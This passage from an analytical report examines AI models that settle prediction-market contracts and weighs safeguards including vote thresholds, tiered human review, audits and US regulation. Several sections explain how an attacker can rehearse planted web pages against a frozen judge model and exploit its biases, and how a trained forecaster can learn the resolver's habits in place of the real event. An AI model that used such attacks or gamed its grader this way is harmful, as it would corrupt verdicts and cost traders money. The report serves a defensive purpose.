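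Turtel and colleagues argued in 2026 that their resolver's errors add noise but don't give the forecaster a reward that depends on its own output. The resolver was a fixed model from another company that never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't persuade it. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and they may also rely on the same outlets. If neither the training news nor the resolver's news covers a region, the forecaster can learn that nothing seems to happen there.

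A test that uses the same resolver would not reveal whether the forecaster had learned that resolver's habits, since the forecaster would do well by predicting the resolver's verdicts. The Metaculus result is better evidence because Metaculus wrote and resolved its questions separately. Turtel and colleagues' model improved by 0.068 on those questions and by 0.045 on the ones their own resolver settled, so it had learned much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's habits.

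Using the same or a related model as the judge matters less when the judgment is simple. Chandak and colleagues used a small Qwen model to grade a larger one, but the small model only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". Its judgments matched those of a model from another company about 97% of the time. The opposite extreme is to reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that rewards rose sharply under this method, and then performance dropped.

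Some developers instead reward good research, using a list of criteria called a rubric. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) explains that rewards based only on outcomes can favor a lucky guess over a well-supported forecast that turns out wrong. Rubrics also provide feedback before the outcome is known. But if a model applies the rubric, the forecaster can still learn to satisfy that model instead of doing good research.

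### Prices that forecast the verdict

Traders have the same incentive as a trained forecaster. Ignoring fees and the wait for payment, a contract that pays $1 for a Yes verdict is worth the probability of that verdict, so its price should be close to v = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

If everyone knows that an event happened but expects a 10% chance that the resolver will miss it, the contract should cost about 90 cents. It should cost the same if the event has a 90% chance of happening and the resolver is perfect, so someone who sees only the price can't tell which is the case. After Venezuela's election, for example, traders were partly betting on how UMA's token holders would apply the rule.

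If one exchange settles a shutdown contract on the signing of a bill and another on an agency's web page, a large difference between the contracts' prices shows that traders expect the two rules to produce different results. It doesn't show that either group of traders is wrong about the shutdown.

Predicting how the resolver will rule is a useful skill for a trader, but it can mislead researchers who treat prices as forecasts of events. Dai and colleagues score a model's question by how much the market price moves when the question is answered. If an exchange clarified its rules that day, the price could move without anybody learning more about the event.

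This also gives markets an advantage when researchers compare them with AI forecasters. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 and the trained model 0.190, but both were scored against Polymarket's own settlements, which its traders were trying to predict. The advantage is probably small. Even a model that knew the true probability of every event would have trailed by the same 0.039 only if the probabilities of the event and the verdict typically differed by about 20 percentage points.

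The problem gets worse when the resolver uses the price as evidence, as UMA's bot does. If a resolver settles unclear cases in favour of whichever side is trading above 50 cents, traders who expect others to buy Yes should buy it too, regardless of what happened. A mistaken price can then lead the resolver to a wrong verdict that matches it.

If a resolver uses the market price to reach its verdicts, a forecaster trained on those verdicts would be rewarded for following the price. Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training because they found that all the models moved towards the crowd's forecast when they could see the price, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price makes the model do its own research, but the reward still depends on the price if the resolver used it.

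## Which safeguards reduce wrong verdicts, and what do they cost?

Most safeguards catch only one kind of mistake. Time and money matter too, because a careful person needs about 13 minutes to settle a question that UMA's bot can settle for half a cent.

The table compares four designs. The last column lists who could corrupt each one, except people who can alter the sources, since they could corrupt any of the four.

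| Design | Accuracy | Delay | Cost | Who else could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model decides (Hall) | Untested, though similar resolvers scored 71–97% | Probably minutes | About half a cent a question, if it costs the same as UMA's bot | Whoever chooses the model and prompt |
| A model proposes, token holders decide (UMA) | 78% for the bot, or 95% without early and ambiguous cases; unknown for the voters | Two hours, or two to four days if there is a vote | A deposit, typically $750, and voters' time | Large token holders |
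| Staff check named sources (Kalshi) | Unknown | Usually short | Staff time on every market | Staff |
| Models settle easy questions, people settle the rest (Kota) | 97.9% on the 47% that models settle | Minutes, or longer with review | Staff time on 53% of questions | Reviewers |

### Fixing the model before anyone bets

In an essay for a16z crypto, Hall proposes recording the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain, so that traders who dislike them can stay out of the market. Hall's best argument is that the model doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable. If it tends to read ambiguous cases a certain way, traders who know this can allow for it in the price.

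Human committees can be harder to predict, and their members may have a stake in the result. Hall gives the example of credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have accused them of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistency.

Predictable rulings help bettors more than they help people who use prices as forecasts. Bettors' guesses about the ruling would be better informed, but prices would still mix those guesses with the event's probability, which is Hall's own complaint about current markets.

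A more serious problem is that an attacker can rehearse against a published, frozen judge. Suppose a planted page has only a 1% chance of changing the model's verdict. If an attacker tries 300 different versions on a private copy, and each has a separate 1% chance, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At half a cent a run, the 300 trials cost $1.50, though a live search could still miss the planted page.

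*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, an essay by Gensyn, a company developing such an oracle, partly accepts the objection. It warns that models' mistakes follow patterns, such as siding with whichever account sounds more confident, and that an attacker who learns the pattern can attack cheaply. Gensyn suggests testing each model on questions with known answers and paying people to find its biases.

An exchange could also publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, which would later prove that nobody had changed it. Or it could draw the model at random from a list when the contract settles. Either measure would make rehearsal harder, but traders would know less about how the judge would decide, and that knowledge is the main attraction of Hall's proposal.

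Freezing a model doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking model changed some of its verdicts when given the same requests twice. Hall recommends starting with low-stakes contracts to build a track record. That is sensible, but a good record on small contracts would be weak evidence that a model could resist attacks on large ones, because few people have a reason to attack a small contract.

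### Letting a model propose and people decide

UMA sums up its policy as "AI proposes and humans decide". A model is good at drafting a first answer quickly, and under this policy anyone who spots a mistake can challenge it before the money is paid out.

People rarely challenge proposals, though, so nearly all of the bot's would become final. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the bot improves. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a person who spends 13 minutes checking each one would need 4 hours and 20 minutes, on average, to find a mistake. At 2%, it would take nearly 11 hours. The losing side of a large contract has a strong reason to check, but perhaps nobody has enough reason to check a small one. UMA lists as an open question how to reward people for challenging wrong AI proposals.

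Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to pay out on a model's verdict alone. Kalshi uses staff to settle its contracts. In mid-2025, UMA's bot published its answers separately from the real proposals, though UMA expected the bot might later make proposals itself. UMA also mentioned other blockchain projects exploring ways for AI to partly replace human judgment, so a smaller platform may already settle contracts this way. A human proposer can also privately ask a model and submit its answer. If nobody objects, the exchange in effect pays out on a model's verdict without knowing it.

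### What a vote could not fix in the suit market

The contract on whether Zelensky would wear a suit covered the period from May 22 to June 30, 2025. Gensyn puts the total trading at over $240 million. The BBC, the *New York Post* and other outlets described his outfit at the NATO summit as a suit, according to Hall, and the first result was Yes. Traders disputed it, and UMA's token holders settled on No. Supporters of No argued that the outfit lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set, according to Wen and colleagues. They also argued that UMA had earlier ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to Gensyn.

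An appeal to token holders can fix a factual mistake. If somebody had proposed Yes based on a doctored photograph, the voters would have had at least a day to find the original. But people disagreed about what "suit" meant, not about what Zelensky had worn, and the vote settled the meaning only after they had placed their bets.

There were good reasons for both answers. Traders who knew about the earlier ruling could expect UMA to be consistent and answer No, while the press coverage supported Yes by showing how people ordinarily use the word. A fixed model would also have had to choose, but traders could have tested it on photographs of similar outfits before betting.

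A vote also doesn't remove the voters' conflicts of interest. Gensyn cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, which found that nine wallets held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, at least one voter had an open bet on the market. The nine wallets were on the winning side almost every time, partly because holders with so many votes largely determine which side wins. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the result of the suit market.

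Sometimes an appeal makes the outcome worse. In another of Gensyn's examples, traders bet on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Gensyn says a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a Yes without any evidence of a deal, settling $7 million in bets.

### Making the model's answer harder to overturn

Gensyn would keep the token vote but require a much larger majority to overturn a model's answer. Let ε be the share of answers the model gets wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn one. If the answer is correct, an attacker needs α of the votes to change it. If it is wrong, an attacker who profits from the mistake needs only 1 − α to block the correction. Gensyn measures the risk as

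vulnerability = max[(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα]

Each term multiplies how often a situation arises by how easy the attack would be. The risk is lowest when α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that means requiring 95% of the votes, which gives a vulnerability of 0.0475. A simple majority would give 0.475. (Gensyn describes UMA's rule as a simple majority, but Polymarket's documentation gives 65%, for which the figure would be 0.33.)

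A 95% threshold would make it very hard for one large holder to overturn a correct answer, as in the minerals case. But anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could block the correction of a wrong one, so in practice the model's answer would be nearly final.

The calculation also assumes that bettors can't influence how often the model is wrong. But someone who plants a false page can cause a mistake and then needs only a few votes to defend it. Gensyn plans to deal with corrupted sources in later work.

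### Relying on staff and named sources

Kalshi's approach has a clear advantage in accountability because a federally regulated company makes the decision and customers know whom to blame. Kota describes Kalshi's staff as fast and reliable, but points out that everyone has to trust a single company.

The other problem is scale, since 1,000 questions at 13 minutes each would take about 217 hours, or a day's work for 27 people. That estimate is probably too high for an exchange with many sports contracts, because looking up a score takes seconds. Kota's experiment doesn't measure how often Kalshi's staff make mistakes, because it treated their settlements as correct.

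### Sending doubtful questions to people

Kota looked for a way to use people only where models are likely to be wrong, and sorted the 1,189 Kalshi questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median, 0.91 out of 1. The table's last column gives the time a reviewer would need to find one error, assuming the reviewer spends 13 minutes per question and makes no mistakes.

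| Models' answers | Questions | Correct | Errors | Review time per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 | About 10 hours |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 | 53 minutes |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 | 31 minutes |

If an exchange lets the models settle only the questions in the first row, it automates 47% of the work with 97.9% accuracy. Letting them settle every unanimous question automates 82%, but accuracy falls to 88.3%. When the models split, the majority is right only 58% of the time, and high confidence doesn't make it more accurate.

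If reviewers made no mistakes, the stricter rule would leave 12 of the 1,189 verdicts wrong (99.0% accuracy overall) and take about 136 hours of review. The looser rule would leave 114 wrong and take about 46 hours. The extra 90 hours seem worthwhile if large bets depend on the verdicts, but perhaps not if a researcher only wants to compare forecasters and the errors don't favour any of them.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Kota chose the cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions. The 0.91 cutoff also won't suit other models, since some produce high confidence scores more often than others. An exchange would need to set its own cutoff on one group of questions and test it on another.

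### Why agreement can't reveal false evidence

Comparing verdicts from models that read the same pages mainly catches reading errors. Suppose each of three models reads a page correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the page is false, a correct reading gives the wrong verdict, so all three agree on the wrong verdict 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. If each model reads correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong about the false page rises to 97%.

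The models' confidence won't help much against forged pages either. A forger can write a page that answers the question directly, with the right names and dates, whereas a genuine report may be vague. The forged page could therefore make the models more confident, and Kota's rule would then settle the question without human review. Missing evidence can cause the same failure, as it did in the question about Glen Powell.

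An exchange could also have a person review every verdict that might attract an attacker because it depends on a single source, involves a very large sum or pays out on a long shot. The Paris temperature bets would probably have qualified as long shots. Using the market price only to select verdicts for review is safer than letting it influence the verdicts, as UMA's bot does.

### Checking the evidence

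Abstention is the simplest protection against missing evidence. A resolver that found only old forecasts of the S&P 500 could have declined to answer and searched again for actual prices. Kota's system instead defaulted to No when one model failed to respond and the other two disagreed. Abstaining means somebody has to settle the question later, and it doesn't protect against a convincing false report.

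A waiting period helps prevent wrong verdicts based on reports that their publishers soon correct, such as AP's story about Russian missiles in Poland and the false entry on the Ukraine map. It would not have helped with the Paris thermometer unless the weather service had corrected the reading in time.

Waiting costs traders little in lost interest, about $274 for holding $1 million two more days at 5% a year. A long wait can do much more harm by giving people time to bet on the verdict and pressure witnesses, as bettors did with Emanuel Fabian. An exchange could reduce this risk by stopping all trading when the period covered by the contract ends. People who had already bet would still have a motive to interfere, but nobody could increase their stake.

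Archived copies preserve what a page showed before any later changes, which helps settle arguments about it. A timestamped copy of OPM's page from just before midnight on November 12 would have been better evidence than the agency's log or traders' memories. Kota saved the search results for every question, so another researcher could rerun the verdicts on the same evidence.

Saving pages takes little effort, but somebody has to do it before a dispute begins. A copy also preserves any false entry on the page at that moment. Saving several copies over a day or two would reveal an entry that appeared and then vanished.

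Several sources with separate origins are the best defence against tampering. Suppose a contract uses the middle reading of three thermometers, and each has a 1% chance of giving a badly wrong reading in the direction that suits an attacker. If these failures are independent, at least two of the three fail only

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

of the time. A determined attacker could tamper with two thermometers, but that is more work and more likely to attract attention.

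Using more sources also leads to more good-faith disagreements, such as those between rival maps of the same battle, so the criteria have to specify what happens when sources conflict. A median works well for temperatures. For an election, an exchange might wait until two of three named organisations agree.

### Writing clearer criteria

Of these measures, only clearer criteria would have prevented the argument over Zelensky's outfit. The rule could have defined a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same material, with or without a tie. Or it could have named three news organisations and required two of them to call the outfit a suit. Both rules are a little silly, but traders would have known in advance what counted as a suit.

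Even careful checks can miss problems with a question. Bosse and colleagues asked expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions that FutureSearch's system produced, and the experts rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The forecasting site Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them.

Models could test a draft rule before anyone bets. A question writer could describe twenty possible outcomes, including awkward ones, and ask several models to settle each. If they disagree about a jacket without a tie, for example, the rule needs another sentence. This is the same kind of rehearsal that helps an attacker, and it would cost the writer a few cents. It would not find problems that nobody imagined, and traders may not read longer rules.

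### Auditing verdicts at random

The safeguards so far are meant to prevent wrong verdicts or catch them before payment. A random audit measures how many they miss. Unlike a review of disputed or split verdicts, it also covers cases where every model agreed and nobody disputed the verdict.

An audit needs many checks to estimate an error rate precisely. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in 100 questions, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate. At 13 minutes per question, the checking took nearly 22 hours. Checking 400 questions would take about 87 hours and, if the share of errors stayed the same, would narrow the interval by about half, to roughly 2.5% to 6.4%.

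Showing that a resolver is very accurate takes even longer. Assuming again that every error rate was equally likely beforehand, an auditor would need 298 correct verdicts in a row, or about 65 hours of checking, to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%.

An audit of 100 verdicts is also too small to measure a bias towards No. About 29% of FutureSearch's verdicts were Yes, so a random sample of 100 would contain roughly 30 events that happened. The expert found one event that the resolver had wrongly recorded as No, and one miss in 30 gives an interval of about 1% to 17% for the share of events the resolver misses. If it missed 17%, a forecaster trained on its verdicts would learn to report 25% for events with a true probability of 30%.

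An auditor can use limited time better by checking more of the verdicts most likely to be wrong, such as those about obscure places, and then weighting each group by its share of all verdicts when estimating the overall error rate. The auditor should also search independently before reading the model's explanation. A false report that every outlet repeated could still fool both the model and the auditor.

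### US rules on contracts that are easy to manipulate

US exchanges such as Kalshi, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, may list only contracts that are not "readily susceptible to manipulation", according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff warned that the risk of manipulation may be higher when a contract depends on the actions of one person or a small group, such as the officials at a sporting event. The staff also expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time and investigate anything unusual. The warning is about people who can control the event, but similar reasoning seems to apply to a contract that depends on one thermometer or one reporter.

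The CFTC also asked the public what to consider when judging an exchange's resolution criteria, including the exchange's procedures for disputes about whether an event occurred (freewritings.law, *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*, 2026).

On September 22, 2026, CFTC staff issued a further advisory on mention markets. It covers bets on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person (*CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026). Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing such contracts. UMA's bot also had trouble settling mention markets.

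Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and new reporting starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This could help investigators connect a suspicious bet to the person who tampered with a source.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. In 2024 it had proposed to ban all such contracts. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the agency will now ask first whether a contract's settlement depends on an event in one of these activities, and then whether the contract is against the public interest. Bets on which army holds a town would presumably need this review. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. None of the provisions that Gayed, Tupikova and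 Law360 describe sets a minimum accuracy for the person or model that settles a contract.
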